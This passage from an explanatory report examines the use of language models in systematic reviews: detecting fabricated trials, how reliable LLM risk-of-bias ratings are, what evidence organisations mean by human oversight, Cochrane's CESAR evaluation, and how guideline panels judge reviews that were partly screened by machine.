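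A pooled result can be traced correctly to its sources at every step and still be false, because a trial's authors invented the data or made a mistake that invalidates it. Suppose the genuine trials average 1.0 fewer migraine days, and a fabricated trial with 20% of the weight reports 5.0 fewer. The pooled estimate becomes 1.8 fewer days. Each number can be traced to a table in a published journal, and a reader who obtained the fabricated trial's spreadsheet might find that it matched the table too.

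Risk-of-bias assessments offer little protection against false data. Cochrane (2026) notes that they were not designed to detect it and fail to do so. During the COVID-19 pandemic, systematic reviews suggested that ivermectin greatly reduced deaths. Health authorities cited in Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* said that some of the trials in those reviews were not authentic. Later high-quality trials suggested little or no benefit.

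*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for identifying problematic trials. It cites an estimate that 26% of the randomised trials submitted to one anaesthesia journal were problematic, and a study of 847 systematic reviews that had included retracted trials. In that study, removing the retracted trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and its direction in just over 8%. Many bad trials are never retracted, or are retracted only after years, so a program that looks up retractions will miss many of them.

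INSPECT-SR has up to 21 checks in four groups. Three cover retractions and other notices about the trial or its authors' other work. Five cover the trial's conduct, including ethical approval, registration and whether recruitment was plausible. Two cover duplicated text or manipulated figures, and eleven cover contradictions and impossible values in the results.

Software can do some of this arithmetic. If 20 patients each recorded a whole number of migraine days, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 5.27 is impossible. In the trial traced above, an effect of −1.5 with a standard error of 0.56 implies a P value of about 0.008, so a printed value of 0.03 would need explaining. Either discrepancy could be a typing error, and a person has to decide how much it matters.

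Two reviewers using INSPECT-SR independently judge each of its four groups of checks, and then the whole trial, as raising "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns", and reach a consensus. There is no scoring formula, but the overall judgement should normally be at least as severe as the worst of the four group judgements. Wilkinson and colleagues advise excluding trials with serious concerns before anyone extracts their data. If trials raise some concerns, the team should compare the pooled estimate with and without them. The tool does not diagnose fraud, because honest mistakes can leave the same signs.

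In user testing, 40 people took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, two reviewers would spend a combined 120 hours on the migraine review's 80 trials, though they could stop early on a trial with an obvious problem. Of the testers, 37 thought their judgements were reasonable, which is encouraging but does not show that the judgements were right. The tool's accuracy is hard to measure because there is no reliable list of untrustworthy trials to compare it with. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retracted trials as that list, since journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary.

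Concerns about a trial can also surface after a review has been published. NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, reversed a recommendation on the "fetal pillow", a device used in some caesarean births, after a trial was retracted. A team that has recorded which report supplied each number can find every estimate that depends on a retracted trial, remove the trial and rerun the analysis the same day.

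## Checking judgements of bias and certainty

A person who has a trial report open can usually tell whether an extracted number is right. A risk-of-bias rating is harder to check because trained reviewers often rate the same paper differently, and each may have good reasons. Someone checking a machine's rating therefore needs something other than a single correct answer to compare it with.

### One trial, two defensible ratings

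The standard tool for assessing bias in randomised trials is *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019). It covers five domains: randomisation, deviations from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting. A reviewer answers 22 signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information" (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, *ROBOTO2*, 2025). Flowcharts convert the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" for each domain, and then for the result as a whole.

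Suppose two reviewers rate the risk of bias in one migraine trial's result at 24 weeks. They agree that the risk is low in three of the domains, but disagree about dropout and allocation concealment. Allocation concealment keeps whoever enrols patients from finding out which group the next patient will join. Without it, a doctor could steer patients with worse migraines towards the drug.

| | What the paper reports | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
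|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers conceal the allocation? | A computer-generated list, but not who held it | "Probably yes", because an experienced trial network ran the study | "No information" |
| Did dropout probably depend on patients' migraines? | 18 of 100 left the drug group and 12 of 100 the placebo group; half gave reasons, mostly unrelated to headache | "Probably no", because the known reasons look harmless | "Probably yes", because more left the drug group and half gave no reason |
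| Randomisation | | Low risk | Some concerns |
| Missing data | | Some concerns | High risk |
| Whole result | | Some concerns | High risk |

Both reviewers have read the paper correctly and followed the flowcharts. They differ only over what is probable, and the paper doesn't settle that.

Reviewer A's reasoning about concealment has a precedent. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Cochrane review of a trial whose report did not describe concealment. The Cochrane authors trusted the trial's experienced investigator and network, and wrote that the details "were likely omitted for word‐count purposes". In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o made a similar inference from hints such as a well-known hospital, and the researchers called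 this optimism bias. The Cochrane authors may have known how that network ran its trials, which would be a better reason for trust than a hospital's reputation. The ratings would be identical, so a checker can see the difference only by reading the reasons.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Two raters who both call most trials "low risk" will often agree even if neither reads the papers. Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this:

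κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The expected agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each category. For example, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, compared ChatGPT-4o's and Cochrane's ratings of 75 trials on the older version of the tool. The two agreed on 50.7% of trials, against 37.1% expected by chance, so κ was 0.136/0.629, or about 0.22.

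Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if nearly all the ratings fall in one category. In the invented example below, two raters judge the same 100 trials as low or high risk, and their ten disagreements split evenly. The last row gives Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently.

| | Ratings evenly split | Nearly all "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "low" | 45 | 88 |
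| Both say "high" | 45 | 2 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected by chance (κ) | 50% | 87% |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Both coefficients are correct. In the right-hand column, the raters agree on almost everything, which is why AC1 is high, but they agree on only two of the 12 trials that at least one of them called high risk. The low κ is therefore more useful to a review team that mainly wants to find the badly run trials.

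The same thing happens with real ratings. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 trials with RoB 2. Gemini Flash 2.0 had a κ of only 0.13 but scored 0.45 on AC2, a version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered categories. The model identified just 5% of the trials that people rated high risk. A reader would also need to know the spread of ratings to interpret otto-SR's high agreement figures.

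### Claude 2 and the argument over its reference standard

In an early test, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) had Claude 2, a model from 2023, apply RoB 2 to 100 trials that Cochrane reviews had already rated (*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*). Claude's overall rating matched Cochrane's for 41% of the trials, and κ, weighted to give partial credit for ratings one step apart, was 0.22. The researchers report in the supplement that a correlation measure without partial credit was only 0.04, and that Claude identified about 5% of the trials that Cochrane rated high risk.

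The human ratings were not a reliable standard either. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite work by Minozzi and colleagues in which four people applied RoB 2 to 70 trials, and their agreement on the overall rating was low (κ = 0.16). In a follow-up on trials of a single topic, κ rose from −0.15 in a pilot to 0.42 after the raters wrote guidance for that topic.

A letter to the journal argued that, with human agreement this poor, nobody could tell whether a κ of 0.22 reflected Claude's errors or noise in Cochrane's ratings. It called for comparing Claude with an expert panel working to a piloted protocol, and objected that Claude had received only compressed versions of the trial protocols. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2026) replied in *Response to: Five methodological considerations* that they had already acknowledged the weakness of Cochrane's ratings as a standard, and that a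 panel would have taken much more time and money. They also warned against relying too heavily on individual κ values.

The letter is right about κ, but the original study contains better evidence. Across the five domains, there were 18 cases where either Claude or Cochrane rated the risk "low" and the other rated it "high". The researchers rechecked the trial reports for all 18. They agreed with Cochrane in six, preferred "some concerns" in the other 12, and never agreed with Claude. So Claude made real errors, but in two-thirds of these cases Cochrane's rating was not clearly right either.

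### Results for newer models

Later tests do not show steady improvement. Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, compared ChatGPT-4o with Cochrane on 84 trials and obtained a κ of 0.51, the highest for an overall RoB 2 rating in these studies. However, 60 of the trials came from one review of exercise for Parkinson's disease. According to the abstract, ChatGPT detected 53% of high-risk trials, but in the table of ratings it detected 21 of 27, or 78%. The 53% appears to be the share of ChatGPT's "high" ratings that matched Cochrane's.

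Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*. OpenAI's o3 and a panel of three people separately rated 50 trials already rated in published meta-analyses.

| Comparison | Same overall rating | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|
| Panel and original authors | 54% | 0.36 |
| o3 and panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| o3 and original authors | 36% | 0.14 |

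The model rated 34% of trials at high risk of bias, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original authors. In the study by Nyrhi and colleagues, o3's agreement with published RoB 2 ratings was only κ = 0.06, and the other three models did little better.

Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, report more encouraging figures for OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 29 trials. With "some concerns" and "high risk" counted as one category, the model was right on 73.1% of domain judgements in a first run and 75.9% in a second. But Cochrane had rated 114 of the 145 judgements low risk, so a program that always chose "low" would have scored 78.6%.

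All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may score higher. A higher score would still be hard to interpret if the people supplying the reference ratings agreed with each other only about half the time.

### How one rating can lower the certainty of the evidence

Review teams use risk-of-bias ratings in GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a whole body of evidence for one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". The team lowers that rating for any of the five reasons described earlier, including risk of bias, usually by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one. GRADE has no formula for turning risk-of-bias ratings into a reduction in certainty. The team considers how much of the evidence comes from trials at high risk and whether those trials could have distorted the estimate.

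Suppose only five of the 80 migraine trials report results at 24 weeks. The trial that the two reviewers rated differently carries 40% of the weight, and another trial, which both rate high risk, carries 15%. If the team adopts Reviewer A's rating, high-risk trials supply 15% of the weight, and the team leaves the certainty at "high". If it adopts Reviewer B's, high-risk trials supply 55%, and the team lowers the certainty to "moderate". If the team had already taken off a level because the estimate was imprecise, Reviewer B's rating would lower the certainty from "moderate" to "low". The pooled estimate is the same either way, so rerunning the analysis wouldn't reveal the difference.

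The same disagreement would probably change nothing for the main result, which pools all 80 trials. A team can find the ratings that matter by moving each one up or down a step and checking whether the team would still choose the same certainty level.

Having a model rate certainty as well would add another uncertain judgement. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested 22 openly available models on clinical claims. It concludes that the strength of the evidence could be recovered from the models' internal representations but not from their stated grades. A review team normally sees only the stated grade. However, the models graded individual claims, which is a different task from applying GRADE to a meta-analysis.

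### Expert range or personal responsibility

One position is that a machine's rating is acceptable if it falls within the range of expert disagreement. If a journal would publish either of two reviewers' ratings, it seems arbitrary to reject one of those ratings because a machine gave it. By this test, o3 did reasonably well. Its overall rating matched one of the two human ratings, or fell between them, for 30 of the 50 trials, according to the trial-level ratings that Gandhi and colleagues publish.

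The test is too easy to pass. A program that answered "some concerns" for every trial, without reading any papers, would have fallen within the human range for 33 of the 50 trials. The test also gets easier when the experts are less reliable, since any answer passes if one says "low" and the other says "high". And some disagreements arise because an expert made an error, which a machine should not get credit for repeating.

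Others hold that a person must take responsibility for each judgement, because it involves weighing reasons. Deciding whether dropout "probably" depended on migraines requires some knowledge of why patients leave trials. A reviewer can explain that decision to a critic and change it if the critic is right. A model can also produce reasons, but it is not accountable for the review.

However, a person can put their name to a rating without weighing the reasons for it. The volunteers who tested RobotReviewer, for example, kept most of its ratings, and nobody knows whether they were right to. Taking real responsibility for a rating also takes time. The reviewers in the study by Huang and colleagues needed an average of 31.5 minutes per trial. At that rate, two people would spend about 84 hours between them rating one outcome across the 80 migraine trials. Even then, two careful people may well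 disagree, as the work by Minozzi and colleagues shows.

Teams already differ in when they involve people. In *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, two authors rated the studies before looking at Claude's ratings. In *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, four AI systems rated the trials and Claude Opus 4.5 reconciled their answers before human review. The first arrangement gives much better evidence that people formed their own view.

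### What a checker can verify

A checker who can't establish that a rating is correct can still verify the facts behind it. In the migraine trial, those facts are the 18 and 12 dropouts, the reasons patients gave, and the absence of any description of concealment in the paper, its supplements or the protocol. Lai and colleagues traced 19 of 74 discrepancies between the model and Cochrane to differences in the information each had extracted, and the other 55 to judgement. Checking facts would therefore address only about a quarter of the disagreements, the ones that have a correct answer. The checker should also confirm which documents the model read. Nyrhi and colleagues found that all four models failed to retrieve public protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers.

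The next check is whether the rating follows from the answers. Claude 2 broke the rule for combining domains in 2 of 100 overall ratings, each time giving "low risk" despite "some concerns" in a domain. Huang and colleagues found a bigger problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 trials where the question was whether patients had kept to their treatment. Its direct ratings of that domain matched the human reviewers' 55% of the time, but applying the flowchart to its own answers raised this to 95%. Always answering "high" would also have scored 95%, so this is weak evidence that the answers were good. The increase does show that the model often failed to apply the rule. Software can apply it instead, as in Chintalapati and colleagues' system, leaving people free to check the answers.

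Checking consistency across trials takes more work, but someone reading one paper at a time would never notice that the model had judged similar trials differently. The checker can group the 80 trials by the relevant facts. If 12 papers say nothing about concealment, and the model answered "probably yes" for five and "no information" for seven, the checker reads its reasons for the five. If the only difference is that those trials took place at a famous hospital, the team should change the five answers. Such inconsistencies are likely, since Claude 2 gave differing ratings for 32 of 100 trials when Eisele-Metzger and colleagues ran it three times.

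A model can also be consistently too strict or too lenient, so the team needs to set the standard. Before rating begins, the team could write down that an undescribed method counts as "no information" whoever ran the trial, and what would make dropout "probably" related to migraines. People would then be responsible for those rules, and would themselves judge the trials whose ratings could change the certainty of the evidence. A reader who disagreed about concealment could challenge one written rule instead of searching through 80 ratings.

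## What evidence organisations mean by human oversight

The organisations that set standards for systematic reviews use "human oversight" to mean three different things: a person is accountable for the review, can intervene in it, or has checked it. A team can write down how a model should judge bias, take responsibility for all 80 ratings, and read only the few that could change the certainty of the evidence. Whether that counts as human oversight depends on which meaning is used.

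### Accountability, the power to intervene, and checking

An accountable person has to correct or withdraw the review if it is wrong. A person with the power to intervene can see the machine's decisions and reverse them. A person who has checked the machine's work has compared particular outputs with the abstracts or papers they are based on.

Suppose the migraine review has a lead author who is accountable for its content. The screening software lists all 10,300 decisions and lets the lead author reverse any of them. The lead author scrolls through the first page and approves the list. The model had excluded four eligible studies, which the lead author could have reinstated, but nobody read their abstracts. The pooled estimate is therefore the same as it would have been if nobody had been accountable or able to reverse the decisions.

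Accountability and the power to intervene are useful, but neither is evidence that anyone checked. An accountable author has a reason to check, and a reader who knows of a missing trial can write to that author. Without a way to reverse decisions, a checker could find errors but not fix them.

Cochrane's own documents use "human oversight" in more than one way. *Right tool, right job*, a June 2026 article by Ella Flemyng, who heads editorial policy at Cochrane, sets out four expectations for authors who use AI. They must take responsibility for the review, demonstrate that the AI will not compromise its rigour, report their use of AI fully, and use it with human oversight. Flemyng then writes that a team that meets the first three has also met the fourth. She describes oversight as a conscious and justified decision to use AI, a meaning closest to accountability.

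When Cochrane chose AI tools for a study of its own, it wanted users to be able to intervene. It gave priority to developers who promised that users would know about every automated decision and could override it, and it excluded tools that carry out several tasks with no human oversight.

### The joint position statement and the two-person rule

Cochrane and JBI published a joint position in November 2025 with the Campbell Collaboration, which produces reviews on social policy, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They remain accountable for the content, methods and findings, and for the decision to use AI. The statement also calls for human oversight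 but does not define the term or specify how much of a machine's output anyone has to read.

Flemyng and colleagues ask review authors to treat AI as one of the trade-offs in planning a review. Review authors should consider who will use the review, how much error those users could tolerate, and how to reduce the risk. They should look for tests of the tool on similar topics and, if still unsure, pilot it within their own review. AI may sometimes improve the work. In a rapid review, a single person often screens the abstracts, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest that using a model as a second reviewer could reduce the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study.

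Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including eligibility decisions, extracted data, risk-of-bias ratings and text about the strength of the evidence. They should give the tool's name, version and dates of use, justify using it, and disclose its limitations and their own interests in it. They should also describe "any steps taken to verify AI‐generated outputs". A team that took no such steps could therefore leave this out and still follow the reporting rules.

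Cochrane's older rule on eligibility is much more specific. In its 2025 wording, Standard C39 calls for "(at least) two people working independently" to determine whether each study is eligible, and *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* marks the standard as mandatory. A person and a model working separately would not satisfy it, however accurate the model was.

The position statement does not discuss C39. A Cochrane author who reads both could reasonably conclude that a model may help with eligibility decisions but never replace either person, or that good evidence about the model's performance would justify an exception. Cochrane does not insist on a second screener for titles and abstracts, which leaves more room for using a model, but the rule was written for teams in which at least one person read each abstract.

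### The five RAISE categories

The position statement draws on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three guidance papers by more than 30 authors from several evidence organisations. The third paper covers choosing and using tools. Its March 2026 version assigns each use of AI to one of five categories. Cochrane reproduces these categories and some of the entries on protocols and searching.

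Two other sources help to fill in the later steps. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* is a presentation that RAISE co-leader James Thomas and his colleague Hair gave to a committee updating American standards for systematic reviews. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* is a summary by Nested Knowledge, a company that sells review software. The company stresses that the summary is its own interpretation, and it has a commercial interest in a generous one.

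| Category | What the team must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Acknowledge and allow for limitations and biases | Exploring the literature with an AI agent, but not the formal search |
| Human verification required | Check the output carefully, which typically means that a person reads all of it | Formulating questions, drafting text, translating search queries |
| Requires validation within the review | Measure performance within the review and judge it adequate | Screening, data extraction, risk-of-bias assessment |
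| Exploratory and supplementary use | Refine the output extensively, or use it only to add to established methods | Writing a search strategy, on Nested Knowledge's reading |
| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on the output | Combining results across studies with a language model, on Nested Knowledge's reading |

"Requires validation within the review" is the category that permits a synthesis nobody fully reads. Flemyng writes that teams using language models must either verify the output or validate the tool in their own review. Nested Knowledge explains that this lets a team use the output without full verification if validation finds it adequate. The migraine team could therefore test its screener on part of the collection, judge the results good enough, and never open the other abstracts.

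This permission is clearest for screening. Nested Knowledge summarises the guidance on extraction as calling for people to check a model's output for invented and missing data, and for an evaluation in the relevant field. For risk of bias, its summary describes the model as a supplement to human appraisal. But for both tasks, the company advises its own customers to either verify everything or validate the tool as adequate. The second option would let a team skip the full review of the output.

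The guidance still requires a person to read every sentence of a discussion section drafted by a model. It also requires ordinary statistical software to do the pooling. The migraine team might therefore read all of the prose but few of the 10,000 excluded abstracts, even though a wrongly excluded study is far less likely to be noticed later than a clumsy paragraph. This is partly reasonable, because a person can read a draft in half an hour, and screening decisions, unlike prose, can be scored as right or wrong.

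The protection that validation gives depends on what counts as adequate. The RAISE category gives "comparable to human performance" as an example without specifying which humans. Judging by the trial with 280 volunteers, a model with 88% recall would be comparable to a single screener but much worse than a pair. The definition also sets no sample size, so a team could rely on a sample too small to show much.

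In a teaching example from *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz imagine a regularly updated review of public health measures against the effects of climate change, which a national government will use to set policy. They suggest that if the tool performs acceptably, it could make the title and abstract decisions, with disagreements flagged and an "ability to audit all decisions". This would let people intervene, but nothing in the example obliges anyone to carry out an audit, so checking could be skipped. A short slide may, however, leave out what the speakers would expect in practice.

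### The CESAR study

Cochrane is now testing automated and semi-automated methods inside real reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for this study, known as CESAR. The study's design borrows from the platform trials of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which researchers compared several treatments with one control group, dropped those that did badly and added new ones without starting a new trial.

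Gartlehner, who leads the study, gave more detail in a talk of the same name in April 2026. The researchers plan to use 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. People will screen titles and abstracts, screen full texts and extract data in the conventional way, and every tool will be compared with this same human-only work. Each task will also have semi-automated and fully automated versions. The team will repeat the fully automated tasks ten times within a day to see how much the results vary, and will record how errors affect the meta-analyses and certainty ratings.

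The fully automated arms are especially useful because they can show what a tool does before anyone corrects it. Comparing them with the semi-automated arms could show how much the human check contributes, which the earlier study within six reviews did not show. But 10 to 15 reviews chosen for convenience are too few to show how a tool will do on every kind of question, and Gartlehner describes the analysis as exploratory.

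Cochrane received 48 submissions from developers, and 18 passed an initial screening. It shortlisted nine and removed two that had no public evaluation studies. Advisers ranked the other seven and chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, leaving five in reserve. Cochrane based these choices on information from the developers and had not yet tested the tools in practice. It says that selection is not an endorsement.

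At planned interim points, the researchers will stop using a tool that crosses either limit on any measure. Flemyng gives these limits for accuracy:

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if even the optimistic end of the 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | Below 92% | Below 97% |
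| Major errors in data extraction | Above 3% | Above 2% |

A tool can stay in under these rules without having shown that its recall reaches 95%. The rules remove tools that have little chance of reaching that level, which is sensible at an interim stage. A tool that keeps 90 of 100 eligible studies stays in because the exact 95% interval for its recall runs from about 82% to 95.1%. If there are only 20 eligible studies, a tool can miss three of them and stay in.

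The limits for extraction may be stricter than what human reviewers achieve. If CESAR calculates sensitivity the same way as the study within six reviews, both of that study's workflows, including the human-only one, would fall below the 92% limit. The thresholds were based partly on a survey reported in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025), so they reflect what people expect of AI as well as what human reviewers have achieved.

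The study has some awkward financial connections. Gartlehner disclosed that RTI International, one of the two institutions he listed in his talk, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal financial interest in either tool. Cochrane also pays both companies a small amount to take part, which it says allows a binding contract on matters such as data protection.

Cochrane has already had one dispute over conflicts of interest involving Nested Knowledge. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’* reports that a Cochrane journal invited the company's chief executive to submit an article about its software, published it, and retracted it a few months later. The authors had declared their equity in the company. The dispute does not show that CESAR will favour Nested Knowledge, and fixing the thresholds in advance limits the room for favouritism. But it is important that the people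 judging errors do not know which tool produced them, and that the full counts become public.

The protocol appeared in a journal in August 2026, but the results were not yet available. Cochrane had said in March that it hoped to have them in the latter part of the year.

### Reporting who checked what

Readers outside the team depend on what the authors report. PRISMA already covers human checking in some detail. Under EQUATOR Network's *Selection Process*, authors should report how many reviewers screened each record and whether they worked independently. If the migraine team followed this guidance, it would have to report that no person had screened most of the 10,000 excluded records.

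Cochrane has also improved its template for disclosing AI use. In the November 2025 position statement's version, Cochrane asked authors to justify the tool and explain how they had validated it. The version in Flemyng's article adds a line on the degree of human oversight, "such as any steps taken to review, verify, or override" the output, which at least prompts authors to describe checking separately from responsibility.

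Several groups have proposed more detailed standards, such as PRISMA-trAIce and L-PRISMA. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) bases another proposal on 888 papers about automating reviews. Among papers since 2023, 38.0% of those about software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of those about language models. The gap may partly reflect different aims, since someone who uses a commercial product to get a review done is not necessarily studying it. Of 118 language-model papers with wholly positive verdicts, 52% reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance its intended role required.

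PRISMA-LLM has three layers. The first is a universal checklist covering the system, its task, its inputs and outputs, human oversight, evaluation and failures. The second has five levels of technical detail to report, from the version and settings of an off-the-shelf product to how AI agents pass work to one another. The third calls for stronger evaluation when the output can change which studies enter a review or what it concludes, when people check little of the output, or when errors would be hard to trace or undo.

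Zabaleta and Lin stress that the five levels measure how much there is to disclose, not how risky the system is. The migraine team's screener may be one model with one prompt, which puts it at the second level, but it excluded 10,000 records. An elaborate group of agents that only tidied the prose would be at the fifth level and could do much less harm.

Good reporting can help readers tell one kind of oversight from another, but it cannot make up for missing checks, and Zabaleta and Lin do not claim that their checklist certifies a review's quality. "The authors reviewed the AI's output" could mean that they approved a list. If the report instead says "Two people independently read 400 of the 10,000 exclusions, chosen at random, and found none eligible", readers can calculate how many studies the machine might have missed.

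### Are the rules too strict or too permissive?

Some researchers think the guidance has been slow to allow tools that could save a lot of work. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues observed in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) that after nearly two decades of research on machine learning, guidelines still did not allow its use to reduce human screening. They attributed this to uncertainty about whether studies would be missed, and proposed better rules for when to stop screening. Delay also means that doctors go on using old reviews while they wait for new ones.

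Testing also lags behind the tools. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner warns that conventional evaluations may be out of date before anyone uses them. Asking every team to validate its tool deals with this, but when few studies are eligible, auditing the exclusions can take up all the time the machine saved. A small team with one question also cannot spread the work of validation over many reviews, as a large organisation can.

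Another complaint is that the rules are unfair, because human teams do not have to measure their recall before they publish or prove that a tired second reviewer added anything. One careful person working with a well-tested model may do better than two careless people, yet C39 would accept only the two people.

The opposite complaint is that the rules leave too many decisions to the people who want to use the tools. Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreement on how well a tool must perform. A team can therefore choose its own threshold, run its own validation and judge the result. It has a strong incentive to find the tool adequate, because otherwise it has to do the work by hand.

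Rupa Sarkar, whom Cochrane appointed editor-in-chief in March 2026, is more cautious than the guidance her organisation supports. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, she argues that current tools are far from ready for mainstream use and that human experts need to verify their output because models can invent information. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out screening decisions that no person reads, even after successful validation. She also reports that, in Cochrane's experience so far, each review has taken longer with the tools than by hand, because both the software and its users need long training.

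The extra time is a serious objection to the tools' main selling point, though it may shrink as teams gain experience. Sarkar's argument about secrecy is less convincing. She writes that there is no way to examine whether a closed system favours trials whose results suit one drug company, but outsiders can test this even if they cannot inspect how the system works. They can give it matched abstracts that differ only in the company or the result and compare its decisions.

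Sarkar's proposal might ease both complaints. She would like AI to help build shared databases, such as one of all studies on malaria treatments, which people would verify once and many review teams could use. If ten reviews needed the same trial, one careful check could replace ten hurried ones. But any error it missed would enter all ten reviews, so the shared data would need more thorough checking than a single team usually gives its own. Each team would still have to decide which studies fitted its question.

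The two complaints are compatible because they concern different rules. C39 may be too strict because it never lets a model replace a second person, whatever the evidence, while the validation category is too permissive because it lets a team decide what counts as adequate after seeing the results. Flemyng already advises authors to set their thresholds in advance, and organisations could require this. The migraine team would then state in its protocol the lowest recall it would accept, how many known eligible studies or randomly chosen excluded records it would use to check that the model reached it, and who would read the records if the model failed.

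## How guideline panels, health technology assessors and clinicians can decide what to rely on

A team that states in advance how much recall it will accept does so mainly for people outside the team. A guideline panel, an agency deciding whether a health service should pay for a drug, and a doctor treating a patient will not screen 10,300 records again. They have to decide how far to trust the review, which is harder when its authors have not read all of it.

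### Trust in the authors, the tool and the review itself

Readers often trust a systematic review because they trust its authors to be honest and to know the evidence. An author who has screened 10,300 abstracts knows what was in them. The lead author of the migraine review may be just as honest, but knows nothing about the 9,600 excluded abstracts that nobody opened. That author's reputation is a reason to believe that the team wrote sensible criteria, drew its sample at random and reported what it found, but it is not evidence about the unread abstracts.

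The tool's record on earlier reviews can partly make up for this. Flemyng and Lenkewitz give review authors a list of warning signs that outside readers can use too, such as performance claims that rest only on the developer's own tests. They also ask their audience to compare a medical student who scored 95% in the final exam after seeing a leaked copy with one who scored 68% without cheating. A language model that does very well on published Cochrane reviews may be like the first student if its training data included those reviews. A good record also goes out of date when the developer replaces the model.

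A reader who combines the tool's record with a check of the current review can often conclude more than either would support alone. Suppose the record suggests that the migraine team's screener finds about 95% of eligible studies in nine reviews out of ten, and only 75% in the tenth. Since it kept 80 eligible studies, it has missed about four in the first case and about 27 in the second. A random sample of 400 of the 10,000 exclusions would contain no eligible studies 85% of the time if four were missing, and 33% of the time if 27 were. After a clean sample, the probability that this is one of the bad reviews is

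(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.85) = 4%

If the tool has no relevant record and the reader thinks a bad review is as likely as a good one, the same clean sample leaves a 28% chance that the screener missed a quarter of the evidence. A clean sample of 2,000 would bring that chance below 1% from either starting estimate. So a small audit can be fairly reassuring about a well-tested tool, but it can't replace the testing.

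### From a review to a recommendation

A guideline panel usually includes clinicians, patients and specialists in research methods. The panel chooses a question and the outcomes that matter, then receives a systematic review with a pooled estimate and a GRADE certainty rating for each outcome. The members weigh benefits against harms, and consider costs and what patients want. A strong recommendation means that nearly all patients should have the treatment, while a conditional one leaves more of the decision to the individual patient and doctor.

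Most panel members never open the trial reports, and they can't detect a screening failure from the certainty rating. Review teams lower the rating for signs of unpublished results, but none of GRADE's five reasons for lowering it covers trials that the team retrieved and wrongly discarded. A "high" rating is therefore reliable only if the review is reasonably complete.

A panel that commissions its own review can state, before anyone sees the results, the smallest benefit that would justify a recommendation. The review team can then work out how many errors it would take to push the estimate below that. The panel's clinical experts can also list the trials they know. If the review includes all the eligible ones, this is better evidence that it is complete than a test with trials the review team chose, because the team could not have tuned the search or the prompt to find the experts' trials.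 Experts mostly remember famous trials, though, and some experts took part in those trials.

Panels can also rely on only part of a review. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) sometimes starts from another group's systematic review. According to IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025), its staff first examine the review's criteria and search. They then use the studies the search found, but not the other group's data or judgements of the trials.

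That division is sensible for a conventional review but awkward for one that a machine screened, because the list of studies is the hardest part for an outsider to check. A panel can check the data by reopening 80 papers, but to check the list it has to look through 10,000 exclusions.

### When a company submits the review

Health technology assessment is the official appraisal of a treatment's benefits and costs, which informs whether a health system pays for it. Assessment agencies often start from a systematic review submitted by the company that sells the treatment. They want searches no more than three to six months old, which gives companies a strong reason to automate. The company also profits if its review favours the treatment.

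IQWiG already assumes that such reviews may be incomplete. For every dossier on a new drug, its staff evaluate the company's searches and study selection. Depending on what they find, they may run their own search, repeat the selection or check a random sample of the citations the company excluded. They may also consult the European Medicines Agency's published report on its evaluation of the drug for approval. IQWiG describes these steps as a check on whether the company's set of studies is complete, not as an attempt to find all the evidence itself.

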